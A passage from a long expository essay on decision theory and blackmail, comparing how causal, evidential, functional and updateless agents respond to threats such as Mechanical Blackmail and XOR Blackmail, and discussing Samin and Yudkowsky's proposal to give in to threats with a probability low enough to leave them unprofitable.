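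Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent choosing among policies need not ignore what is on the page, because it can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation. That is usually the best policy, and the agent behaves differently from anyone else only when another policy has better expected results, as can happen when somebody is predicting its response. They add that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really reading a demand or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction of how it would react to one.

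*Assure and Threaten* has been named as a forerunner of UDT, but the view Gauthier had given up by then is a closer match. In 1984 he held that an agent should keep to a policy that was a good bet when adopted, even after losing the bet, as an updateless agent does. If the predictor errs and threatens a target that refuses, the target loses 100 and does not consider whether the policy has gained it more than it has lost.

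### Forecasts that depend on the same computation

Policy selection alone doesn't deal with every blackmailer. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from code stolen before the agent could rewrite itself. No policy the agent adopts now can change the stolen copy, so an agent that compares policies only by their causal effects pays. UDT therefore also needs the agent to consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at this idea independently.

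Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, build a theory around this idea. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under CDT, each treats the other's choice as fixed and sees that defecting adds $1,000 whatever that choice is, so both defect and get $1,000. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), each recognizes that the same reasoning will produce both choices. Each therefore compares the outcome if that reasoning leads both to cooperate with the outcome if it leads both to defect, so both cooperate and get $1 million.

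Neither twin causes the other's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show it too, because both are computing the same sum. A predictor with a good model of an agent is related to that agent in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and distinguish it from mere correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, and painting one green would leave the other pink. EDT doesn't distinguish between the two relations, which a threatener can exploit with a letter known as XOR Blackmail.

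In slightly simplified notation, the difference between CDT and FDT is small. An agent that has observed *x* chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

CDT: E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), *x*)

FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

Here *V* is the value of the outcome and E its expected value. The operator *do* sets something to a given value in the agent's model of the world and recalculates everything that depends on it. CDT applies *do* to the agent's physical act, so only the act's effects change. FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure, so any forecast that depends on that output changes too.

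A causal agent treats the observation *x* as a fact about the world that stays fixed while it compares acts. A functional agent treats *x* as the input to its decision procedure, so it can consider that it might never have received *x* if the procedure's output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which is very close to UDT, but they think choosing policies instead of acts matters only in certain problems with several agents.

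### Mechanical Blackmail

Their main example of a threat is *Mechanical Blackmail*, a more general form of Counterfactual Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1 million. Starting the program automatically sends a blackmail letter. Only the target can then stop the program, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the target perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

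A CDT target that has just received the letter reasons that the program is already running and that it must lose either $1,000 or $1 million, so it pays. An EDT target also pays, because it already knows from the letter that it has been threatened. The blackmailer can predict this, so she threatens both kinds of target. Either kind would buy a device that bound it to refuse, if it had the chance before the threat.

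A target that follows FDT takes into account that the blackmailer has predicted how its decision procedure responds to the letter. If the procedure pays, the blackmailer will have started the program, and the target loses $1,000. If it refuses, the blackmailer will have left the program alone, and the target loses nothing. The target therefore refuses, and because the blackmailer knows this, no letter is sent.

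Real blackmailers make mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the blackmailer threatens a target that would refuse, and *t* the chance that she threatens one that would pay. A policy of refusing costs *e* × harm on average, and a policy of paying costs *t* × payment. Refusing is the better policy when

*e* × harm < *t* × payment,

or equivalently when *e* ÷ *t* is less than payment ÷ harm. The right-hand side is Ellsberg's critical risk. It also set the limit in the previous section on how many threats could still reach a target that had bound itself. An agent that follows FDT therefore refuses in the same circumstances in which binding itself early would have been worthwhile, but it doesn't have to pay for the device or know about the threat in advance.

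In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, so *t* is 1 and the break-even error rate is $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an error rate of 0.09%. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses. They also say that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

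At 0.09%, about nine in every 10,000 refusers receive a letter and lose $1 million each. Under the theory, they should refuse even while holding the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because agents with this policy lose less on average. Critics object that the average is no longer relevant to someone who already has the letter. The two sides disagree about whether to judge acts or policies.

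### What the threatener has to be like

This case for refusing depends on a threatener who forecasts what the target will do, acts on the forecast and is rarely wrong. Mechanical Blackmail favors refusal because the threat is so dangerous to the blackmailer. She stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1 million, so she needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment before she starts the program. If half of her potential targets would pay and half would refuse, she profits only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one in 1,000 refusers. Refusing is also the better policy for a target when her error rate is below one in 1,000. If she makes enough mistakes for paying to be the better policy, she loses money and should stop making threats.

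But if payers outnumber refusers ten to one, the blackmailer can threaten almost 1% of the refusers by mistake and still profit. Refusing could then cost nearly $10,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so an FDT agent would pay.

A threatener with little to lose is harder to deter. In the first section's example, where half of all targets would pay, a threatener whose forecasts are right 90% of the time threatens everyone. A refuser then loses 100 and a payer loses 10, so paying is the better policy. If the forecasts are right 97% of the time, the threatener does better by sparing the targets it expects to refuse. Payers then lose 9.7 on average and refusers lose 3, so refusing becomes the better policy.

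The forecast must also depend on how the target makes decisions. Suppose a blackmailer targets dentists because dentists usually pay. A dentist who resolves to refuse will still get the letter, because the forecast, like the color of the calculators, doesn't depend on how that dentist decides. A dentist following FDT would therefore pay, unless they thought enough other dentists were reasoning the same way.

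That exception could matter for threats sent out in bulk. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who each receive $1 million if all ten spend $1,000 to vote. If all ten know that they follow CDT, none votes, but if they follow FDT, each recognizes that the others will reach the same conclusion, and they all vote. By the same reasoning, an agent that receives a blackmail email sent to a million people might refuse even though the sender knows nothing about that agent in particular. If enough recipients reason alike and the sender could foresee their refusal, the emails would not have been worth sending. The argument fails if most of the others pay or delete the message without much thought, because their choices then don't follow from the same reasoning as the agent's.

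When a threatener will go ahead whatever the target does, *e* and *t* are both 1, and UDT and FDT recommend paying whenever the payment is smaller than the harm. Being good at prediction can even work against an agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9 without trying to predict it. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, its best reply. A threatener who can credibly ignore the target's policy has the same advantage as this human.

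### Supposing the impossible

FDT and UDT also share a central unsolved problem. To decide whether to pay, the agent has to consider what would follow if its decision procedure returned "pay" and what would follow if it returned "refuse". But the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, so it can have only one output for a given input. If that output is "refuse", supposing that it is "pay" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 3159. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so logic alone doesn't determine what the blackmailer would have done in that case.

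One approach is to give the agent a diagram showing how every forecast, copy and act depends on the output of its decision procedure. The agent can then change that output in the diagram and trace the consequences, as it would in a causal diagram. Soares and Fallenstein explain why nobody knows how to draw such a diagram in general. Whoever draws it would have to recognize copies of the procedure that are written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. They would also have to include an opponent that acts as the agent does 80% of the time, and people who have only a rough idea of how the agent thinks.

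Their other approach replaces the diagram with a search for proofs. The search starts with the best possible outcome and looks for a policy that provably leads there if the agent's algorithm selects it. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome. In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, $100 million or $150 million. The search selects refusal because it finds a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing. There is no such proof for paying, because the researcher would blackmail an agent that pays.

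This works in simple cases, but the search needs an idealized computer that can tell whether a proof exists. It also has trouble with chance events, where there may be no policy that provably leads to a particular outcome. And it can give the wrong answer about a very simple program. Suppose a program can earn 3, 2 or 1 by choosing "high", "medium" or "low", and is written to always choose "low". The search can prove that the program doesn't choose "medium". It can then prove that if the program did choose "medium" it would earn 3, because a false premise implies anything. So it may report "medium" as the best choice. An agent that uses the search to make its own decisions avoids this error, but that doesn't explain what "would have happened" means for other programs.

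Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in 2017 that this was the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They considered the problem technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians routinely work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that may turn out to be impossible. They also argued that causal theorists have a similar problem, because a causal agent dealing with a perfect predictor imagines acting differently while the prediction stays the same, which is also impossible.

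For perfect predictors and exact copies, the missing theory makes little practical difference, because the forecast would clearly match the choice. Most human blackmailers make much rougher forecasts. Whether the victim should refuse then depends on *e* and *t*, the chances of being threatened under a policy of refusing and a policy of paying. Someone who has always paid has no record of refusing from which to estimate *e*. They have to judge how different they would have seemed to the blackmailer if their reasoning had led them to refuse, and FDT does not yet include a general method for doing this.

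## How evidential reasoning can be exploited without a threat

Evidential and causal agents both pay a blackmailer once they have received the demand. An evidential agent will also pay someone who cannot hurt it, as long as that person is honest, predicts the agent well and knows something the agent would like to know.

The usual example is *XOR Blackmail*, named after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million in damage. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will refuse. Otherwise the predictor sends nothing. The letter explains this rule but doesn't reveal whether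 she has termites.

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No termites | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose she follows EDT and receives the letter. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has termites and loses $1 million. Paying is better news, so she pays.

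Under CDT she refuses, because sending money won't change whether the house has termites, so paying leaves her $1,000 worse off either way. Under FDT she also refuses, but for a different reason. If her decision procedure gave a different answer, the predictor would have made a different forecast, which would change whether the letter arrived but not whether the house had termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by imagining an agent who has termites and refused to pay, and asking her what would have happened if she had paid. A causal agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would also have lost $1,000, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. A functional agent answers that she would never have received the letter.

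The two policies are easy to compare. Let *p* be the chance of termites before any letter arrives. The average losses are

Paying: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

Refusing: *p* × $1,000,000

If *p* is 1%, a policy of paying loses $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing loses $10,000. The extra $990 does not reduce the risk of termites, which is the same under both policies. A payer receives the letter only when there are no termites, which is 99% of the time, while a refuser receives it only in the 1% of cases when there are.

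The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it is right 99% of the time and applies its rule using its prediction of what the homeowner will do. With *p* still at 1%, a homeowner holding the letter has a 50% chance of termites if she refuses and about a 0.01% chance if she pays. Under EDT, that difference is worth far more than $1,000. Even a predictor that is right 52% of the time could collect, because the chance of termites would still be about 0.16 percentage points lower given that she pays, which is worth about $1,600 when the damage is $1 million.

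An evidential agent may also pay much more than its original expected loss. In *Evidential Blackmail*, the stock-market version that Soares and Fallenstein published first, a researcher sends a trading program a message asking for $100 million. Before the message, a possible scandal had a 0.4% chance of costing the program $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. Under EDT, the program pays the $100 million.

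### A demand with no threat behind it

XOR Blackmail doesn't fit even the wide definition of blackmail that decision theorists use. Yudkowsky objects to the name for this reason in *Termite dilemma*, and in his version of the letter the sender says they did not put the termites there. The sender has no punishment to carry out if the homeowner refuses, so the homeowner doesn't need to ask whether a threat is credible, and nobody gains by committing first.

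Refusing the termite letter is also much safer than refusing in Mechanical Blackmail, where a refuser loses $1 million if the blackmailer misjudges them. The homeowner loses nothing by refusing, however inaccurate the predictor is.

As with blackmail, the agent attracts demands by being predictably willing to pay. In Yudkowsky's version, the sender can look for evidential agents who can afford $1,000 and whose houses are sound, and write only to them. Causal and functional agents won't pay, so an honest sender can write to them only if they do have termites. The sender might occasionally do so to build credibility with evidential agents, which would give the causal and functional agents a free warning.

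### How evidentialists reply

The philosopher Ellery Eells offered a general defense of EDT, the *tickle defense*, that works against some older counterexamples. In many of them, a hidden condition makes the agent want to do something and also causes harm. For example, a lesion might cause both a love of smoking and cancer, which makes smoking look like bad news. Eells pointed out that an agent who feels the craving already has the bad news and learns nothing more by smoking. This defense doesn't help with the termite letter, which links the termites to what the homeowner does and not to what she feels. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

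They also reject a repair called *ratification*, which requires an act to look best even after the agent supposes that it has settled on it. Paying passes this test, because a homeowner who is sure she will pay still regards refusing as a sign of termites. She would refuse if she gave paying a probability of exactly zero, because EDT could not then evaluate paying. But somebody would first have to work out that she should refuse and convince her that she was certain to do so.

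A better reply is that she should commit to refusing before the letter comes. EDT recommends this because her future response is not yet evidence about termites. If she were sure to meet this predictor and *p* were 1%, she should be willing to spend up to $990 on the commitment. She can also explain that her advice to herself changes later because refusing becomes evidence of termites only once the letter has arrived.

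This helps only people who expect the letter. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an essay about a related puzzle, notes that an evidential agent needs to understand the whole situation and be able to commit before it learns the crucial fact. Someone who has never heard of the scheme can't do either before the letter arrives. She could still adopt a general rule against paying for good news, but she would have to think of it in advance.

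An evidentialist can avoid the need for foresight by evaluating policies instead of acts, as an updateless agent does. Under the probabilities the homeowner held before the letter arrived, a policy of refusing does better than a policy of paying by an expected (1 − *p*) × $1,000, so she refuses even with the letter in her hand. This solves the problem but gives up part of EDT's appeal. She now chooses an act that, given her current beliefs, is conclusive evidence of termites, and it is hard to say that she is still acting on the evidence she has.

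Other evidentialists deny that paying is irrational. In a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Weirich (2015) says the dispute is over whether rational choice aims at good effects or good news. Ahmed's book defends the second view. David Lewis had objected in 1981 that this view amounts to "managing the news" and makes a virtue of behaving like an ostrich. In later work, Ahmed answers that the comparison would be fair if a theory recommended tampering with one's own beliefs, say by taking a pill that made everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill. The homeowner who pays does not deceive herself either, because her house really is free of termites.

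Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Ahmed about the pill but still think Lewis was right. They accept XOR Blackmail as evidence for Lewis's charge and offer a case they consider stronger because it has no outside predictor. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture or release a prisoner, John. He then sees a light flash red or green in each of two rounds. Each flash has a 90% chance of being red if they are going to torture him and a 10% chance if they are going to release him. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will respond to red in the same way each time. He now sees a red light.

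John can't change how the coin landed, but if he is someone who pays, he will see red more often, so a red light is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his chance of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. These figures come from a variant in which one flash is bright and the other dim, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when someone may have had the same experience twice. Under EDT he pays, although the captors torture payers just as often as anyone else. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company to send false migraine warnings so that each warning will be less upsetting. They concede that a ratification requirement would plausibly stop John from paying, but they are skeptical of such requirements because these sometimes rule out every option.

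Such cases are awkward for evidentialists because a popular argument for EDT is that it makes people richer. In *Newcomb's problem*, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Evidential agents take only the closed box and usually get the million, while causal agents take both and usually get $1,000.

Whether evidential agents also do better with the termite letter depends on which homeowners one counts. Payers lose more on average among all homeowners, but among those who have received the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1 million each. A causal theorist will object that the second comparison is unfair because every refuser in that group had termites before the letter was written. Causal theorists make much the same objection to evidentialists about Newcomb's problem, where the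 agents who leave the $1,000 are mostly the ones with a full box.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that evidentialists can't consistently rely on wealth. He describes a guessing game in which an evidential agent earns 42 on average and a follower of one form of CDT earns 127. He doesn't conclude that EDT is false, because for almost any two theories there are games that favor each. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, lists XOR Blackmail among the problems that still lack a consensus, and suggests this is partly because theorists rarely define what performing well means.

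### Selling boxes to a causal agent

Causal agents can lose money to a predictor too. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two closed boxes priced at $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she didn't expect him to take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

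Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents by buying it. Agents that follow EDT or FDT decline the offer.

A causal agent treats the boxes' contents as fixed and relies on the beliefs he had before choosing. He can't think it more than 50% likely that she expected him to take the first box and also more than 50% likely that she expected him to take the second, so he must think at least one box has a 50% or better chance of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it and expects to gain at least 50 cents. After paying, he realizes that she probably foresaw his choice, and he wishes he had chosen differently.

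The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the box she expected the buyer not to take. He would value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he bought would contain 94.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had beaten people 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, which suggests that many people are predictable enough.

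An extra offer turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself to decline on Tuesday, and he foresees that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. Under CDT, he therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by turning down both offers.

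In the main reply, *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that a causal agent should use the beliefs he had before he started deliberating. In his preferred version of CDT, a choice has to look best at the moment it is made. As the buyer leans towards one box, he becomes more confident that it is empty, so the other looks better. Buying neither isn't stable either, because both boxes would then probably be full, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer takes a full box at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average, which is more than an evidential agent gets by declining. He then has no reason to pay on Monday.

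This defense depends on the buyer being able to surprise the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a computer program with no outside source of randomness can't surprise a seller who has read its code. Even if the buyer has a coin, the seller might predict the toss and leave both boxes empty. Schwarz accepts that no choice is stable when the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. He thinks buying neither box is then intuitively better than buying one, but he could also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance. On that view, a buyer who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday might be right to pay 20 cents to prevent it.

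Other repairs change CDT more. If the buyer followed the policy he would have chosen on Monday, he would refuse to pay the 20 cents but would still buy a box if the seller made only the Tuesday offer. He could instead consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Since either box might be empty, he would buy neither, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer give this as an example of the substantial change they think CDT needs.

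They admit that EDT also gives different advice at different times, but consider the causal buyer's inconsistency worse. The evidential homeowner changes her mind because she reads a letter, whereas nothing relevant happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. Even so, a predictor could charge her for protection in much the same way. Suppose she can't bind herself, *p* is 1%, and the predictor offers in advance never to write to her in return for $500. She expects to lose $990 by paying whenever the letter arrives, so under EDT she accepts, although ignoring both the offer and the letter would have cost her nothing.

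## The view that an agent should give in some of the time

A target that always gives in attracts threats, but one that always refuses suffers the full harm whenever someone threatens it anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mikhail Samin propose that the target instead give in with some probability, set just low enough that the threatener gains nothing by making the threat. A threatener who understands this policy has no reason to threaten the target, and if one does anyway, the target still escapes the harm some of the time.

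### Dividing ten dollars

The idea comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a responder some share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and otherwise both get nothing. Under CDT, a responder takes any offer above zero, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder who turned down everything below an even split would give proposers no reason to make such low offers, but would also get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought $4.99 was fair.

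Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests that a responder who considers $5 fair should accept an offer of $4 slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The proposer is trying to keep $6, and 5/6 of $6 is $5. It therefore averages a little less than the $5 it could have had for certain by offering an even split. The responder averages about $3.33, where a flat refusal would have left it with nothing. In general, the responder accepts an offer of *q* dollars with probability

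(5 ÷ (10 − *q*))^1.01.

The exponent gives the proposer a reason to be fair by making its average payoff fall slightly with every dollar it holds back. Without the exponent, the proposer would average $5 whatever it offered. The table compares this rule with acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from an experiment.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average |
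| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People also give in some of the time, but they reject low offers much more often than they need to in order to make those offers unprofitable. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of the Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%. Yudkowsky thinks rejecting this often may make sense if some responders are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept $3 out of $10 only 70% of the time, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but pushovers accept it 90% of the time, which earns $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a pushover and the proposer can't tell which, offering everyone $3 earns more than an even split. The other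 responders would then have to reject more often to make low offers unprofitable again.

Gentler rules than a flat refusal are easy to find. A reader of Samin's post suggested accepting an offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so 40% for $4 out of $10. This rule also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but it makes both players lose the money far more often than necessary.

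### Why the odds must be public and the roll must not

Game theorists already knew that committing to a gamble can be better than committing to an action. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which a leader chooses Up or Down and a follower chooses Left or Right. The follower gets 1 for matching Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. The leader gets 1 for choosing Up, plus 2 if the follower chooses Right. If they move at the same time, the leader chooses Up, the follower chooses Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower chooses Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to choose Down with 51% probability and Up otherwise. Right is still the follower's better choice, so the leader averages 2.49.

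A target under threat is in a similar position. Paying is tempting once a committed threat has arrived, and the target can pay some of the time, as long as the odds of paying are too low to change the threatener's behavior. The threatener has to know these odds but must not know the result in advance. If the target rolled its die early and let the result show, threateners would wait for the rolls that meant "pay".

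Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to randomized promises and threats, though there the threatener is usually the one who randomizes.

### From chicken to blackmail

Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, extends the rule from offers to threats. Write *F* for the other side's fair payoff, *D* for what it gets if the agent gives in to its demand, and *R* for what it gets if the agent refuses. The demand doesn't pay as long as the agent gives in with a probability below

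(*F* − *R*) ÷ (*D* − *R*).

Samin's main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, both get 0, and if neither does, both get −100. Tossing a coin for who swerves would be fair, and would give each driver 2 on average. If the other driver instead commits to going straight, the formula gives 102 ÷ 105, so the agent swerves about 97% of the time. The other driver then averages slightly less than 2 and would have done better to accept the coin toss. The agent averages about −4, which is worse than the −1 it would get by always swerving but far better than −100.

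This policy helps the target much less in the standard blackmail game. The threatener's fair gain is 0, which is what it would get by leaving the target alone, so the formula gives the 1/21 threshold from the first section, and the target must pay less often than that. If the target is threatened anyway, it loses about 95.7 on average, instead of the 100 it would lose by always refusing.

The difference comes from how much the threatener loses when a threat fails. The other driver loses 100 in a crash, so even a 3% chance of one is enough to deter the demand. The blackmailer loses only 1 by punishing, so it takes near-certain refusal to deter it. If the blackmailer lost more by punishing, the target could give in more often and still deter the threat.

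| Threatener's loss from punishing | Target can pay up to | Target's average loss if threatened anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8% | 95.7 |
| 20 | 50% | 55 |
| 100 | 83% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 11.8 |

Mechanical Blackmail is the extreme case, because the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1 million if it refuses. The target can pay almost 99.9% of the time and still make the threat unprofitable. If the blackmailer threatens it by mistake, this target loses about $2,000 on average, whereas an agent that always refuses loses $1 million. Always paying is better than always refusing once the blackmailer's error rate exceeds 0.1%, but it is better than paying almost 99.9% of the time only if that rate exceeds about 50%.

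This looks like a large improvement on the flat refusal that Yudkowsky and Soares recommended for the same case. But the agent still has to refuse when the die roll requires it. A causal agent would ignore the die and pay, unless it had set up a machine beforehand to roll the die and lock the account. Samin instead assumes that the agent follows a theory like FDT or UDT, so it needs no machine.

The rule is so far a proposal about what a good decision theory should recommend, and nobody has derived it from one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that no plausible system had produced a formal solution, and a commenter on Samin's post recalled that Yudkowsky had more recently called it an open problem. Samin replied that it would be moderately surprising if UDT or FDT preferred some other policy.

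### Getting the odds right

To choose how often to give in, the target needs to know what the threatener would gain and lose. Suppose that in the standard game the target believes the threatener would lose 5 by punishing, when it would really lose 1. The target then gives in almost 20% of the time, and the threatener gains about 3 per attempt on average. A threatener that has already committed to carrying out its threat therefore has good reason to exaggerate how much punishing will hurt it. Samin recommends always refusing if the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, and otherwise giving in with a probability low enough to be safe on any reasonable estimate. This is sensible, but it loses part of the benefit the method was supposed to provide.

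The threatener also needs good information, because a target that pays as often as it safely can leaves the threatener only slightly worse off for trying. Suppose punishing costs the threatener 20, and it breaks even if the target pays half the time. If the target pays 49% of the time but the threatener guesses 51%, it will go ahead. If the target never pays, the threatener would have to overestimate by more than 50 percentage points to make the same mistake. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using the rule at work, had a similar worry that publishing odds lets optimists talk themselves into making a low offer.

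How much this matters depends again on the cost of a failed threat. When that cost is 20, the target that pays 49% of the time loses 55.9 per threat, so it does better than one that always refuses unless it receives nearly 80% more threats. In the standard game, giving in saves so little that 5% more threats would leave the target worse off than always refusing would.

A target's past behavior may not reveal its odds of paying. In Mechanical Blackmail, a target that pays 99.8% of the time has an 82% chance of paying 100 blackmailers in a row. If it does, its record is the same as that of a target that always pays. The target therefore needs some way to publish its odds and prove that it keeps to them.

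*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to do this. Before a yearly review, an employee at a financial technology company told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible result: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They received an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered to publish a hash of a random seed, a kind of digital fingerprint, so the boss could check the result, but the boss thought this unnecessary.

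Trust was enough because the two worked together and the employee ran a risk analytics team. One reader warned that in most workplaces the same announcement would look like a nasty trick and do lasting damage. The example also leaves out the hardest case, because the employee never had to act on a roll that told them to leave.

Verification is harder still when lives are at stake. A reader asked Samin how anyone could follow the policy in public without being accused of gambling with people's lives. Suggestions included publishing statistics on past decisions instead of rolling dice on television, and never giving in to certain kinds of threat. Another reader thought being unpredictable would be enough, as nuclear powers often are. Unpredictability may frighten an opponent, but a threatener who doesn't know the odds can also overestimate the chance that the target will give in.

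### One roll or several

The calculations assume a single demand. In the discussion of Samin's post, a reader pointed out that a proposer could open with a terrible offer, which the responder would accept about half the time, and improve it slightly after each rejection. A blackmailer could similarly repeat the demand before carrying out the punishment. If the target had an independent 1/21 chance of paying each time, a blackmailer who asked up to 15 times would collect more than half the time.

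The target can avoid this by rolling once per threat and ignoring repeats. Bargainers have a harder problem, because they may want to hear a better offer. Suppose a responder rejects all further unfair offers but will still take a fair one. A proposer can then ask for a 9:1 split, get it about half the time, and fall back on 5:5 when it fails. The proposer earns about $7 on average and the responder about $3. One proposal was to reject every first offer, explain the policy, and roll only on the other side's final offer. But a bargainer sometimes improves its offer because it has learned something, and nobody in the discussion found a rule that would allow for this without rewarding people who only pretended to have learned something.

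The other side's alternatives matter for the same reason. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, notes that selling half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price does not deter a buyer who can buy the other half on the same terms from another seller.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

That 2013 post contains an earlier version of the idea, without the randomness. Two players can get 12 each by cooperating, or 8 each if bargaining fails. The first thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first should get 11. If the first player accepted that division, others would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second player, because the second player then gets less than the 12 that the first considers fair.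 *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes this approach by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful settlement, in which each player gets what the other considers its fair share, here 11 and 12. But a player's demands then no longer affect its own payoff. A commenter objected that a player could therefore hurt the other without losing anything, and might do so out of mild spite. In Yudkowsky's version, a player's payoff falls slightly with each step it takes away from fairness. The exponent in his ultimatum formula serves the same purpose.

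An agent can reach compromises of this kind by rolling dice, even when it can only say yes or no. This helps most when the two sides nearly agree on what is fair. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two artificial agents that have each committed to punishing bullies but end up in all-out war because they define a fair bargain slightly differently. Under the probabilistic rule, a responder who thinks $5 is fair would accept $4.99 about 99.8% of the time, so the two sides would lose almost nothing on average.

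Larger disagreements about fairness cause larger losses. A reader of Samin's post argued that real disputes involve so many considerations that two honest parties may have very different ideas of fairness, and that the rule could then be nearly as destructive as never giving in. The parties could reduce the damage by moving towards each other's standard after repeated rejections, but a stubborn opponent can exploit an agent known to do this. Samin answered that an adult dealing with strangers probably shouldn't adjust their standard. This protects them from exploitation but doesn't reduce the losses.

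Agents can still disagree about whether a demand is blackmail, so the difficulty remains even though a threatener's fair gain is zero. The 2013 definition of fair dealing was stricter about threats, since it ruled out ever giving in to blackmail.

### The rolling boulder

Samin's post recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if the stone's behavior doesn't depend on the agent's response. A reader objected that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car, and would be right to, because a policy of refusing to swerve doesn't deter boulders. If agents gave way to boulders, though, threateners would have a reason to make themselves look like boulders, or to avoid thinking about their targets at all.

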